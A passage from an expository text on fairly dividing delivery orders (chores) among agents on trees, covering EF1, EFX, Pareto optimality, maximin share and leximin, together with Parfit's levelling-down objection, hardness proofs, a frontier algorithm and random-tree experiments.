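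In the first PO allocation, agent 1 has p₁, p₂, p₃ and r′, and agent 2 has q and r. Agent 2 covers five topics but would cover all seven with agent 1's books instead, and six if any one of those books were removed, so the allocation is not EF1. The other PO allocation is its mirror image and fails in the same way.

Two agents with submodular values can always combine EF1 and PO when there are at most five goods, so six is the smallest number that can produce a conflict. For two agents, there is always a PO allocation of goods that is ⅔-EF1, but no fraction above ¾ can be guaranteed. The conflict is much worse for chores, where no positive fraction of EF1 can be guaranteed together with PO.

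If the same six items are chores, such as lessons that a teacher has to prepare topic by topic, no allocation is both EF1 and PO. The PO cost profiles are (7, 0), (6, 2) and (5, 4). In the (5, 4) profile, one agent has p₁ and p₂, and the other has p₃, q, r and r′. Each of the second agent's five topics is needed for at least two of its chores, so dropping any one chore does not reduce its cost, and the envy remains. For chores, however, a conflict can arise even without differences between agents, as the delivery trees show.

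*When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives a counterexample with worse inefficiency, using two agents and eight goods. There are three goods of one type and five of another. Values rise quickly and then almost level off, so any four goods are worth at least 3 to either agent, and no bundle is worth more than 4. An allocation is EF1 only if each agent gets four goods, but for every such split, some uneven split makes both agents better off. For one choice of numbers, moving from an even split to an uneven one raises one agent's value from about 3.5 to about 3.67 and the other's from about 3.83 to about 4.

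So EF1 there rules out even weak Pareto optimality, which an allocation fails only if another makes everyone better off. The conflict can be less severe on the delivery trees, since (5, 4) on the seven-order tree and (m, m − 1) on the dead-end road are both weakly Pareto optimal. In each of these profiles, one driver does all the avoidable travel, and removing it would not make the other better off.

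### Exact envy-freeness and EFX

Replacing EF1 with exact envy-freeness does not make waste less likely. On the tree with two two-house roads, h–a–d and h–b–c, the bundles {a, c} and {b, d} are envy-free and cost 3 each. Giving each agent a whole road would lower both costs to 2, so the allocation is not even weakly Pareto optimal. Comparing the two bundles does not reveal this, because each costs 1 more than a whole road.

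In this example, envy-freeness permits waste but does not require it, since giving each driver a whole road is also envy-free. On the three-house tree, envy-freeness requires waste, because one driver has a cost of 2 for going to v, and the other can match that cost only by serving both u and w. EF1 permits the costs (2, 1), which avoid this waste.

A condition between the two is envy-freeness up to any item (EFX). EF1 requires that dropping some order end the envy, whereas EFX requires that dropping any order end it:

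c(Aᵢ \ {x}) ≤ c(Aⱼ) for every order x in Aᵢ.

Hosseini and colleagues note that every delivery tree has an EFX allocation and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. This follows from a general theorem about agents with identical costs. When agents' costs differ, an EFX allocation may not exist, even if the costs are additive. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, construct such a case with four agents and 13 chores. Three chores cost every agent 20. Five others each cost 1 for two of the agents and 7 for the other two, and the last five have these costs reversed.

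On a tree, EFX is hard to reconcile with efficiency. Under EFX, an envious driver may not hold an order that lies on the way to another of their orders, because dropping it would save no travel and the envy would remain. But a planner avoids waste by giving such orders to the driver who already passes them. On the three-house tree, the allocation {w, v} and {u} is EF1 and PO. It is not EFX, because the first driver would still have to travel 2 edges to v after dropping w. The only other PO allocation gives everything to one driver, which is not EFX either.

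Hosseini and colleagues prove that every allocation that is both EFX and PO is fully envy-free if there are at least as many orders as drivers and no vertex, including the hub, has more than one dead end directly attached to it. Under these conditions, an allocation can be both EFX and PO only when the drivers' costs can be exactly equal.

He and Tao find a related conflict for additive chores. For every n ≥ 4, they construct a problem with n agents in which each agent's cost for each chore is one of two positive values and no EFX allocation is PO. Mahara's theorem guarantees that the same problem has an allocation that is both EF1 and PO, so the conflict comes from requiring EFX instead of EF1.

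Under a second definition of EFX, based on the test that Chen and Liu use for their refined leximin rule, the envied agent receives a copy of the chore. With additive costs and identical agents, adding the chore to one bundle closes the gap by as much as removing it from the other, but this does not hold on the seven-order tree. There, the first driver's bundle {e, f, g} costs 5 and the second driver's bundle {a, b, c, d} costs 4. Giving the second driver a copy of e raises that driver's cost to 5 and ends the envy, and a copy of f or g would raise it further. Taking e from the first driver saves nothing. The allocation is therefore EFX under Chen and Liu's definition but not under the one that Hosseini and colleagues use.

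### Levelling down

Moving from (5, 3) to (5, 4) on the seven-order tree satisfies EF1 but lengthens one driver's trip without shortening the other's. On a dead-end road with 100 houses, satisfying EF1 means sending the idle driver on a trip of 99 edges, which again does not shorten the other driver's trip.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the general problem the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, it seems that removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when this harms the better-off and benefits nobody. An egalitarian would then have to say that blinding the sighted would be in one way better, although it would not help the blind, and Parfit found this very hard to believe. His alternative, the priority view, gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, but gives equality itself no value. It never favours (5, 4) over (5,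 3), because no one benefits. Leximin and the power sums avoid the objection for the same reason.

Many egalitarians accept the conclusion but deny that it is absurd. For them, equality is one of several values, including people's welfare, so they can say that (5, 4) is better than (5, 3) with respect to equality but worse overall. This position is consistent and makes egalitarianism much less alarming, but it does not support requiring every allocation to satisfy EF1. A pluralist has to weigh the extra edge against the smaller gap, and on the 100-house road it would take a great deal of equality to outweigh the second driver's 99 edges.

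Larry Temkin, another philosopher, challenged the objection's assumption that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He pointed to cases of desert. If the wicked end up better off than the saintly, many people think something is wrong, even if the saints would gain nothing from a change. Similarly, suppose the second driver on the seven-order tree got the lighter route by lying about a bad back. Some people would then think (5, 4) fairer than (5, 3), even though it shortens nobody's trip. The example weakens Parfit's assumption by showing that desert can matter independently of anyone's welfare, but the drivers in the model have done nothing to deserve different routes.

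Even someone who values equality in itself has a poor reason to insist on EF1. In the table above, moving e makes the costs equal, and moving d or f leaves a gap of 1. Moving g produces costs of 4 and 7, which widens the gap from 2 to 3, yet the resulting allocation satisfies EF1, although the original does not. An egalitarian who wanted to level down would do better to demand equal costs.

Another defence treats EF1 as a test of whether an envious agent has a legitimate complaint. Mackenzie and Suzuki give the usual rationale that any envy left in an EF1 allocation is due to the indivisibility of a single item. An agent can reasonably accept a disadvantage that exists only because a chore can't be divided. In the (5, 3) allocation, the first driver would still be envious whichever single chore was removed, so by this test the driver has a legitimate complaint.

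The rationale fits additive chores well. If agents with the same additive costs could split every chore, they could all have equal shares without waste. On a tree, splitting the parcel for g would not split the trip, because a driver carrying any part of it still has to travel all 5 edges to g. The first driver can complain about having the longer trip, but no division of the work would make the longest trip shorter, and sending the second driver to d would not resolve the complaint.

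## When a division can be both envy-free up to one item and Pareto optimal

Hosseini and colleagues prove that on a tree where every edge has length 1, any allocation that is both EF1 and PO, if one exists, is leximin optimal and therefore also MMS.

Neither EF1 nor PO alone guarantees MMS. On the seven-order tree, the bundles {c, d, e, g} and {a, b, f} are EF1, but the first costs 6, one more than the minimax share. Giving everything to one agent is PO, but exceeds the share by 2. The converse also fails, since allocations with the leximin profile (5, 3) are MMS and PO but never EF1.

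### Why the costs can differ by at most 1

The first step is to show that no two agents' costs differ by more than 1 in an allocation that is both EF1 and PO. If an EF1 allocation's highest cost, H, is at least 2 more than its lowest cost, L, the proof constructs another allocation that Pareto dominates it.

Take an agent with cost H. By EF1, removing one of this agent's orders would bring its cost down to L or less, saving at least 2 edges. Let the agent's worst order be the one whose removal saves the most, and consider the vertex just before it on the path from the hub. If that vertex were the hub, or if the same agent served it, removing the worst order would save at most the edge between the two. The vertex must therefore be an order that another agent serves.

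That other agent already travels to within one edge of the worst order. Serving that order would add at most 1 edge to their trip, whereas it adds at least 2 to its current owner's. Handing it over would lower the total but could lengthen the receiver's trip, so it need not be a Pareto improvement. In the proof, the two agents instead swap everything except the worst order. Since all agents have the same costs, the receiver of a bundle travels exactly as far as its previous owner did.

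On the seven-order tree, the bundles {a, c, g} and {b, d, e, f} cost 7 and 4. This allocation is EF1 because without g the first agent's cost would be 3, which is less than the second agent's 4. If the agents swap everything except g, the first has {b, d, e, f, g} and the second has {a, c}, at costs of 5 and 3. Serving g adds only 1 to the first agent's new bundle because that bundle already includes f, the vertex before g. Both agents' costs fall, so the original allocation is not PO. The new allocation isn't EF1, but a Pareto improvement doesn't have to be.

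The swap works whenever the agent who serves the previous vertex has a cost below H. Call that agent j and their cost C. After the swap:

- The agent who had cost H has j's old bundle and the worst order, at a cost of at most C + 1. This is no more than H.
- Agent j has the rest of the other bundle, at a cost of at most L. This is no more than C.

At least one of them is strictly better off. If C is less than H − 1, the first agent's cost falls. If C equals H − 1, it is more than L, so agent j's cost falls.

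### When the busiest agents form a cycle

If agent j also has cost H, the swap could leave the first agent with a cost of H + 1. The next step is then to find the agent who serves the vertex before agent j's own worst order. If this agent also has cost H, the search continues. There are finitely many agents, so the search eventually reaches one with a lower cost or returns to one it has already visited. In the first case, the last two agents on the chain make the swap.

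In the second case, some agents with cost H form a cycle in which each one serves the vertex before the previous agent's worst order. Each agent passes their worst order to the next, which saves them at least 2 edges, and receives an order that adds at most 1, so every trip in the cycle becomes shorter.

This exchange has one exception, when the vertex before one agent's worst order is itself the next agent's worst order. The next agent would then be giving away the stop that keeps the extra distance to the incoming order short. In that case a single handover is enough. The agent who goes to the farther order already passes the nearer one and can take it without travelling any extra edges, while its previous owner saves at least 2 edges.

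A cycle requires at least three agents, because two must have the highest cost and another must have a lower one. A small example has three agents and two roads of three houses each:

```
p3 --- p2 --- p1 --- h --- q1 --- q2 --- q3
```

Suppose the agents' bundles are {p3, q2}, {q3, p2} and {p1, q1}, with costs 5, 5 and 2. The allocation is EF1, since dropping p3 would reduce the first agent's cost to 2, and dropping q3 would do the same for the second.

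The first agent's worst order is p3, and the second agent serves p2, the house before it. If these two swapped everything except p3, the first would have {q3, p2, p3} at a cost of 6, more than before. But the second agent's worst order is q3, and the first agent serves q2, so the two form a cycle. Exchanging p3 for q3 gives them {q2, q3} and {p2, p3}, and the costs fall to 3, 3 and 2.

### From a small gap to leximin

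The second step relies on costs being whole numbers. If no two costs differ by more than 1, every agent's cost is either the highest cost, H, or H − 1. Suppose that another allocation leximin dominates this one, and compare the two cost profiles, which run from highest to lowest, at the first place where they differ. The new profile's number there is smaller by at least 1, and its later numbers are no larger than that. In the old profile, no later number is more than 1 below the number at that place.

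So no entry of the new profile is higher than the corresponding entry of the old one, and at least one is lower. After the agents swap bundles if necessary, the new allocation Pareto dominates the old one. This is impossible if the old allocation was Pareto optimal, so that allocation must have been leximin optimal.

For example, a leximin improvement on (5, 5, 4) can lower the first 5, in which case all costs are at most 4. It can also keep the first 5 and lower the second, in which case the last two costs are at most 4, or keep both 5s and lower the 4. None of these changes raises any entry. In contrast, (4, 4) is a leximin improvement on (5, 3) that raises the second cost from 3 to 4. This conflict between the agents can arise when the gap between their costs is 2, but not when it is 1.

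### The difference-of-1 test

By the theorem, a tree has an allocation that is both EF1 and PO if and only if the costs in a leximin optimal allocation differ by at most 1. All leximin optimal allocations of a tree have the same profile, so checking one is enough.

The two steps above prove one direction. The other direction starts with a leximin optimal allocation whose costs differ by at most 1. This allocation is PO because every leximin optimal allocation is. It is also EF1, because any agent with work can save at least one edge by dropping their order farthest from the hub, which brings their cost down to at most that of anyone they envy.

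EF1 depends on which orders produce the costs, so of two allocations with the same cost profile, one can be EF1 and the other not. When PO is also required, the cost profile alone determines whether an allocation qualifies. Every allocation that is both EF1 and PO has the leximin profile, and if that profile passes the test, every allocation with those costs is both EF1 and PO.

The seven-order tree fails because its leximin profile is (5, 3). Adding an eighth order next to the hub, on its own edge, changes the profile to (5, 4), so the tree passes. One agent still goes to g at a cost of 5, serving b, d, e and f on the way, and the other serves a, c and the new order at a cost of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

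Even with the eighth order, no EF1 allocation has the lowest total cost. An SO allocation has to give all six orders from b to g to one agent, so its most even profile is (6, 2). Dropping one order would leave the first agent with a cost of 5, still more than the other agent's 2. The EF1 and PO allocation has a total cost of 9, one more than the minimum.

Adding more single houses next to the hub changes the answer several times. The table shows the results for two agents.

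| Orders | Leximin profile | Total | EF1 with PO | EF1 with SO | MMS with SO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (5, 3) | 8 | no | no | no |
| 8 | (5, 4) | 9 | yes | no | no |
| 9 | (5, 5) | 10 | yes | no | no |
| 10 | (6, 4) | 10 | no | no | yes |
| 11 | (6, 5) | 11 | yes | yes | yes |
| 12 | (6, 6) | 12 | yes | yes | yes |

With ten orders, the test fails again. Some agent now has to travel at least 6 edges, so the agent who goes to g can also serve c without raising the highest cost. The other agent then serves the four single houses, and the profile is (6, 4). If the other agent also served c, the costs would be 5 and 6 and the allocation would be EF1, but it would waste an edge.

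With 11 or more orders, there are enough single houses to balance the large branch. The leximin allocation then also has the lowest total cost, so it is SO, PO, MMS and EF1. The same is true of every tree where some allocation is both EF1 and SO. Such an allocation is also PO, so by the theorem it has the leximin profile. Every leximin optimal allocation shares that profile and therefore also has the lowest total cost.

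### What EF1 adds to leximin

On an unweighted tree, someone who accepts Pareto optimality never needs EF1 to choose between allocations. If the agents' costs in a leximin optimal allocation differ by at most 1, every leximin optimal allocation is EF1. If they differ by more, every EF1 allocation leaves some agent with a trip that could be shortened without lengthening anyone else's, so none is Pareto optimal.

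The objections to leximin therefore also apply to requiring both EF1 and PO. On the trunk tree with seven orders, for example, anyone who requires both must also choose (6, 6) over (7, 0).

With four agents and 100 orders on the longer version of that tree, only the profile (97, 97, 97, 97) satisfies both conditions. Compromises such as (98, 98, 0, 0) fail EF1 because each working agent would still travel 97 edges after dropping an order, while the other two agents travel none. Although EF1 tolerates some envy, combined with PO it is as demanding here as leximin.

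A defender of leximin could cite the theorem as support. EF1 is based on comparisons between agents, while leximin is based on the size of the heaviest burdens. When two different ideas of fairness lead to the same allocation, we have some reason to trust it. But the agreement depends heavily on the assumption that every edge has length 1.

### Why the theorem needs unit edges

Suppose four houses stand at the ends of separate roads from the hub, with lengths 2, 2, 1 and 1. If one agent serves the two far houses and the other serves the two near ones, the costs are 4 and 2. Dropping a far house would reduce the first agent's cost to 2, so the allocation is EF1. No roads overlap, so every allocation has a total of 6 and all of them are PO. But if each agent served one far house and one near house, both would travel 3. The minimax share is 3, so the first allocation is not MMS. (Hosseini and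 colleagues use the same four numbers as the values of goods, to show that EF1 does not imply MMS even when agents have identical additive values.)

The exchange argument fails at its first step. Dropping a far house saves 2 edges' worth of travel, but the vertex before that house is the hub, so no other agent already travels most of the way there. With unit edges, an agent who saves 2 always passes another agent's order.

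Putting houses at the midpoints of the two long roads restores the theorem. Call the roads h–p1–p2 and h–q1–q2, and let r and s be the single houses. If one agent serves every house on both long roads and the other serves r and s, the costs are still 4 and 2, but the allocation is no longer EF1, since dropping p2 saves the first agent only 1 when it must still travel to p1. If the second agent takes p1, the costs are 4 and 3 and EF1 holds, but the allocation is not PO because the first agent already passes p1 on the way to p2. The only way to satisfy both conditions is for each agent to travel 3, for example by giving each agent one long road and one single house.

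The theorem therefore requires an order at every vertex and edges of equal length. These conditions suit leaflet delivery to every door, but they suit a parcel round less well, because most houses receive nothing on a given day and a stretch of road without deliveries acts as one long edge.

The difference-of-1 test can also fail when roads have unequal lengths. If the only two houses are at the ends of separate roads of lengths 10 and 1, two agents can take one each. Their costs differ by 9, but the allocation is PO, and it is EF1 because dropping the far house leaves its agent with no trip.

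Hosseini and colleagues leave the relationship between EF1 and MMS on weighted trees and on networks with loops to future research. Hosseini and Schierreich allow edges of different lengths, but they concentrate on MMS and non-wastefulness, which are compatible whatever the lengths are.

### How often the conditions are compatible

To see how common compatible trees are, Hosseini and colleagues generated 1,000 random trees of each size from 10 to 100 vertices, in steps of 10, and tested each with two to six agents. They left out the combination of MMS and PO, which every tree allows.

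The trees came from random Prüfer sequences, so every labelled tree of a given size was equally likely. For N vertices, a program draws a list of N − 2 vertex labels at random, with repeats allowed, and each list corresponds to exactly one tree.

For each tree, a recursive algorithm computed the Pareto frontier, which contains only one allocation for each cost profile. This would normally be too little information to check EF1, but the difference-of-1 test requires only the gap between the highest and lowest costs in the leximin profile.

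The table shows the percentage of trees that had an allocation that was both EF1 and PO.

| Agents | 10 vertices | 30 vertices | 50 vertices | 70 vertices | 100 vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 54 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 3 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 37 | 46 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

EF1 and PO conflict on many trees, not just a few carefully chosen ones. Even in the most favourable setting, with two agents and 100 vertices, more than a quarter of the trees had no allocation that satisfied both conditions, and with six agents nearly all the trees had no such allocation.

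Hosseini and colleagues attribute the effect of size to flexibility, since a larger tree offers more ways to divide the orders fairly and efficiently. The seven-order tree partly illustrates this as it grows. One long road dominates it at first, and extra houses elsewhere eventually let the agents even out their costs, although the tenth order shows that progress need not be steady.

More agents make the test harder because all of their costs have to be within 1 of each other. The tree with two three-house roads passes with two agents, who can take one road each at a cost of 3. With three agents, the leximin profile is (3, 3, 0), because the two agents who go to the ends of the roads already pass every other house. In any PO allocation, an agent who works must serve at least one dead end, so a tree with fewer dead ends than agents leaves somebody idle. This is common in small trees. A random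 ten-vertex tree has only about four dead ends on average, which helps explain why almost none passed with six agents.

### Fairness at the lowest total cost

EF1 and SO were compatible less often when there were more agents. They were also compatible less often in larger trees, because of the centre test. If the hub is equally likely to be any vertex, the chance that it lies in the centre is at most 20 percent in a tree of ten vertices and at most 2 percent in a tree of 100.

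For two agents, EF1 with PO and EF1 with SO therefore move in opposite directions. About 72 percent of the trees with 100 vertices allowed EF1 with PO, but only around 2 percent can be expected to allow EF1 with SO. On most large trees that allow EF1 with PO, two agents who divide the work this way must travel farther in total than one agent would alone.

EF1 and SO are harder to combine when there are more agents because, if there are enough orders for everybody to have work, each agent needs at least one whole branch. Six agents therefore need a hub with at least six neighbours. A vertex has one more neighbour than the number of times its label appears in the tree's Prüfer sequence, so in a random tree of 100 vertices the hub's label would have to appear at least five times among 98 random draws. The chance of that is below 1 in 200.

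By contrast, the share of trees that allowed an allocation to be both MMS and SO hardly depended on the number of agents, especially for small trees. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that this is because MMS only protects the worst-off agent. In a small tree with many agents, some will probably have no orders, and their number doesn't affect whether an allocation is MMS. On the tree with two three-house roads, giving each road to a different agent is both MMS and SO whether there are two agents or six, but it is EF1 only if there are two.

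These frequencies describe random trees, which may differ considerably from real delivery areas. In a random tree, the hub has only one neighbour when its label is missing from the Prüfer sequence, which happens about 43 percent of the time with ten vertices and 37 percent with 100. A socially optimal division of such a tree gives all the work to one agent, so it cannot satisfy MMS unless all the houses stand on a single road. A planner who can choose the depot's location would probably avoid such a site, which could make fair divisions at the lowest total cost more common than in the experiment.

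## Computing the trade-off

Hosseini and colleagues needed the leximin profiles of thousands of random trees with up to 100 vertices for their experiments. They couldn't try every allocation, since two agents can divide 99 orders in 2⁹⁹ ways. Some of the criteria take almost no computation to satisfy, but for others nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of agents grows.

### What is easy

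Giving every order to one agent is always SO, and therefore also PO and non-wasteful.

Finding an EF1 allocation takes slightly more work. Hosseini and colleagues adapt a procedure that Richard Lipton and others published in 2004:

1. Start with empty bundles.
2. Choose an agent whose cost so far is the lowest.
3. Give that agent the unassigned order that adds least to their cost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every order has an owner.

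The result is EF1 because each step gives an order to an agent whose current cost is no higher than anyone else's. If that agent later drops the new order, their cost returns to its earlier level. The other agents' costs can only rise afterwards, so the agent's cost without that order stays no higher than anyone else's until they receive another, when the same reasoning applies. The proof works whichever order the agent receives, and the algorithm chooses the one that adds least only to try to limit travel.

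The table shows one run on the seven-order tree.

| Order | Goes to | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | first | 1 | 0 |
| b | second | 1 | 1 |
| c | first | 3 | 1 |
| d | second | 3 | 2 |
| e | second | 3 | 3 |
| f | first | 6 | 3 |
| g | second | 6 | 5 |

The total is 11, although the EF1 allocation with costs (5, 4) totals 9. The agents were tied before f was assigned, and breaking that tie the other way gives f to the second agent and g to the first, for costs of 7 and 4. The first agent then travels as far for three deliveries as one agent would for all seven.

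One remedy is to hand out only the dead ends in this way, then give every other order to an agent who passes it. This makes the allocation non-wasteful, but it may no longer be EF1. Hosseini and Schierreich prove that two standard procedures of this kind can fail even when an EF1 and non-wasteful allocation exists. For example, suppose three separate roads have 2, 3 and 5 houses. The first agent takes the shortest road, the second takes the next, and the first, who now has the lower cost, takes the longest. The costs are 7 and 3, and dropping one order would only reduce the first agent's cost to 6, so the allocation is not EF1. Giving the two shorter roads to the same agent would make both costs 5.

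### Why the minimax share is hard to find

Finding an MMS allocation is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using 3-Partition, the known hard problem of deciding whether 3k whole numbers with a sum of kT can be split into k groups that each add up to T.

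In the corresponding delivery problem, each number becomes a separate road, or arm, from the hub with that many houses on it, and k agents divide the kT houses. The total cost is at least kT, so the highest cost of any agent is at least T. If the highest cost equals T, every agent has cost exactly T and the total is kT, which makes the allocation SO. Each arm therefore goes to a single agent, and the agents' arms form the required groups. Conversely, any such grouping gives an allocation in which every agent has cost T. So the minimax share is T exactly when such a grouping exists.

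Two agents divide the six arms of a tree, which have 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 houses, 40 in total. The minimax share is 20, since 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 and 6 + 7 + 7 = 20. If the arms instead have 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 houses, the total is still 40, but an equal division is impossible because no combination of the other arms has the 11 houses that would bring the arm of 9 up to 20. The best division is 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 against 6 + 6 + 7 = 19, so the share is 21.

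These two examples are small enough to solve by hand, but no known method stays fast for hundreds of arms and agents. The proof also relies on 3-Partition being hard even when its numbers are small. If it were hard only with large numbers, a single 50-digit number would require an arm with more houses than anyone could list.

Finding a leximin allocation is at least as hard as finding an MMS one, because every leximin allocation is MMS. The same trees show that it is hard to decide whether an allocation can be both EF1 and PO. Each arm has only one dead end, so a PO allocation gives the whole arm to the agent who serves that dead end. Every PO allocation is therefore SO, with an average cost of T. If it is also EF1, the costs differ by at most 1, and since T is a whole number, they all equal T. An allocation that is EF1 and PO, or EF1 and SO, thus exists exactly when the grouping does. The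 leximin profile is (20, 20) for the first list of numbers and (21, 19) for the second, where the costs differ by 2 and so violate EF1.

Hosseini and colleagues state that deciding whether an allocation satisfying both MMS and SO exists is NP-hard, but their reduction shows only that finding one is hard. The reduction uses trees of arms, where such an allocation always exists because repairing any MMS allocation to make it non-wasteful gives each arm to one agent.

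The problem is still NP-hard when every house is within two edges of the hub. Hosseini and Schierreich show this by replacing each arm with a junction next to the hub and attaching as many dead ends to the junction as the number requires. It is also NP-hard when the hub is at the end of a driveway and so has only one neighbour, because the driveway only adds its length to the minimax share.

### The frontier algorithm

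With a small number of agents, a planner can still find the whole Pareto frontier. Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm breaks a tree into its branches, solves each branch as a smaller tree, and combines the answers:

1. Start with a list that contains only the empty allocation.
2. For a neighbour u of the hub, treat u as the hub of everything beyond it and find the frontier of that smaller tree by the same method.
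3. In each allocation found, give u to the agent with the highest cost. Every agent who works in this branch now also travels the edge between u and the real hub.
4. Combine each allocation in the list with each allocation for the new branch, matching the agents in every possible way.
5. Discard any combination that another one Pareto dominates, and keep only one allocation for each cost profile.
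6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the hub's other neighbours.

Keeping only the PO allocations of each branch is safe because each agent's total cost is the sum of its costs in the separate branches. If a change to the division of one branch could lower one agent's cost without raising another's, the same change would improve any allocation of the whole tree that contained that division.

On the seven-order tree, the method first moves out to g and then back toward h. The table lists the profiles that remain at each stage, with costs measured from the temporary hub.

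| Temporary hub | Branches | Profiles kept |
|---|---|---|
| f | {g} | (1, 0) |
| e | {f, g} | (2, 0) |
| d | {e, f, g} | (3, 0) |
| b | {c} and {d, e, f, g} | (5, 0), (4, 1) |
| h | {a} and {b, c, d, e, f, g} | (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 3) |

The first real choice is at b, where one agent can serve both branches or each agent can take one. Moving the hub from b to h adds one edge for each working agent, so (5, 0) becomes (6, 0) and (4, 1) becomes (5, 2). Order a costs 1 and can go to either agent, so (6, 0) becomes (7, 0) or (6, 1), and (5, 2) becomes (6, 2) or (5, 3). The algorithm discards (6, 2) because (6, 1) dominates it.

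### Running time and what the list can answer

All costs are whole numbers from 0 to m, so a list contains at most (m + 1)ⁿ profiles. Combining two lists produces at most n!·(m + 1)²ⁿ allocations, and the algorithm may have to compare each with (m + 1)ⁿ others. It combines lists fewer than m times, so the number of steps grows no faster than m³ⁿ⁺¹, apart from a factor that depends only on n. The paper's theorem gives the exponent as 3n + 2, one more than its proof requires. The number of steps is polynomial in m for any fixed number of agents, but each extra agent raises the exponent by 3.

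The bound is loose. With two agents, for instance, a list keeps at most one profile for each value of the higher cost, so it has at most m + 1 entries rather than (m + 1)². On an ordinary laptop, Hosseini and colleagues computed frontiers for two and three agents on trees with up to 500 vertices. With six agents, they used trees with up to 100 vertices, and the running time rose sharply with tree size.

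Once the list is complete, a planner can answer each question about combining fairness with efficiency by inspecting it.

| Combination | What to look for in the list | Answer for the seven-order tree |
|---|---|---|
| MMS and PO | The leximin profile | (5, 3) |
| EF1 and PO | A leximin profile whose costs differ by at most 1 | None, since the gap is 2 |
| MMS and SO | A profile with total m and no cost above the minimax share | None, since 6 and 7 exceed 5 |
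| EF1 and SO | A leximin profile with total m whose costs differ by at most 1 | None |

The two EF1 checks rely on the theorem that EF1 and PO together imply leximin. For any given power sum, the list also contains an allocation that minimises it, since every minimiser is PO. We can't use the list to find the EF1 allocation with the lowest total, because that allocation may not be PO.

### Trees with a simple shape

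Even with many agents, the shape of the tree can make the problem manageable. Hosseini and Schierreich examined which features of the tree make it easier to find allocations that are both MMS and non-wasteful. Finding such allocations is no harder than finding MMS allocations alone, because the repair procedure is fast. The table includes the frontier algorithm's result for two agents.

| Feature of the problem | Equal edges | Unequal edges |
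|---|---|---|
| Few dead ends | fast | fast |
| Few orders | fast | fast |
| Few junctions | fast | fast if there are also few different lengths |
| Two agents | fast | NP-hard |
| Every house one edge from the hub | fast | NP-hard |
| Every house on a main road or one edge off it | fast | NP-hard |
| Every house within two edges of the hub | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The method for few dead ends uses the fact that, in a non-wasteful allocation, an agent's cost depends only on which dead ends that agent serves. Let Fᵢ(S) be the lowest possible value of the highest cost when i agents share the set S of dead ends. With one agent, F₁(S) = c(S). For more agents, try every set Q that the last agent could take:

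Fᵢ(S) = min over Q ⊆ S of max(c(Q), Fᵢ₋₁(S \ Q)).

This is a compact version of the recursion in the paper. It works because the last agent's cost doesn't depend on how the others divide the remaining dead ends, so the planner needs to store only the best result for each remaining set. On the seven-order tree, the dead ends are a, c and g. If the second agent takes g, the costs are 5 and 3, so the maximum is 5. If it takes a or c instead, the maximum is 6, and if one agent takes everything, the maximum is 7. The minimax share is therefore 5.

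Ten agents can divide 20 dead ends in 10²⁰ ways. The recursion makes about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) comparisons for each agent after the first, because each dead end is in Q, in the rest of S, or outside S. Additional houses along the roads add little computation, since they affect only the calculation of c(Q). A tree with few orders also has few dead ends, so the same method covers it.

The recursion can also find a leximin allocation if the planner stores the best cost profile for each set instead of only the highest cost. Appending the same agent's cost to two profiles doesn't change which one leximin prefers, so the planner only needs to keep the best profile for the first i − 1 agents. On a tree with equal edges, this also determines whether EF1 and PO are compatible.

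For trees with few junctions, Hosseini and Schierreich instead swap houses between agents. They define a junction as any vertex that is not a dead end, so a long road with a house at every vertex has many junctions. If two agents each serve dead ends next to both junction s and junction t, one can trade its houses at s for the other's at t, one for one, until one of them serves no dead ends at one of the junctions. When all edges are equal, no swap raises either agent's cost, because each agent gives up one edge leading to a dead end and takes on another.

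After enough swaps, no two agents share more than one junction. With k junctions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of junctions, so at most that many agents serve dead ends at more than one junction. The algorithm tries every choice of junctions for these agents and uses integer programming, a standard method for problems with whole-number unknowns, to find the number of houses for each agent.

The problem is also manageable when the network is a main road with side streets one edge long, like a highway with small towns just off it. If the hub is at one end, the planner can test a maximum cost q by starting at the far end. The first agent takes dead ends in order until their cost reaches q, then the next agent continues from there. If any houses are left unassigned after the last agent's turn, q is too low. Trying each possible q from the smallest upward finds the minimax share. If the hub is in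 the middle, the method needs some extra cases but still runs in polynomial time.

### How much the number of agents matters

The frontier algorithm would be much more useful if its exponent did not grow with the number of agents. Hosseini and Schierreich show that such an improvement is very unlikely to be possible, and call the algorithm "essentially optimal" in this respect. Their proof uses bin packing, which asks whether items of given sizes fit into k bins of equal capacity. Each item becomes an arm with as many houses as the item's size, and each bin becomes an agent. If the exponent could stay the same for every number of agents, the complexity classes FPT and W[1] would be equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

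That result alone would allow the exponent to grow very slowly. *Tight (S)ETH-based Lower Bounds for Pseudopolynomial Algorithms for Bin Packing* (Bringmann, Dürr and Węgrzycki, 2026) rules this out for bin packing under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a standard problem about logical formulas takes exponential time to solve. If the conjecture holds, the running time of any algorithm for k bins of capacity T either grows exponentially with the number of items or includes T raised to a power proportional to k. The best earlier bound, from 2013, was weaker by a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

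The tree of arms extends this result to deliveries. It has at most kT houses, so an algorithm for trees whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of agents would solve bin packing faster than the bound allows. An exponent smaller than 3n + 2 may be possible, but if the hypothesis is true, it must still be at least some fixed multiple of n.

The frontier algorithm also depends on all agents having the same costs. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar prove that deciding whether EF1 and PO are compatible is NP-hard, even with three agents, when each agent values goods by their own coverage function. Costs in the delivery model are also coverage functions, but all agents share the same one.

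### Unequal edge lengths

The greedy EF1 procedure works on trees with edges of any length, since its proof only requires that extra orders never lower a cost. But varying the edge lengths makes an MMS allocation harder to find. Hosseini and Schierreich prove that finding one is NP-hard for two agents even if every house has its own road from the hub, because dividing the houses then amounts to splitting a list of numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible.

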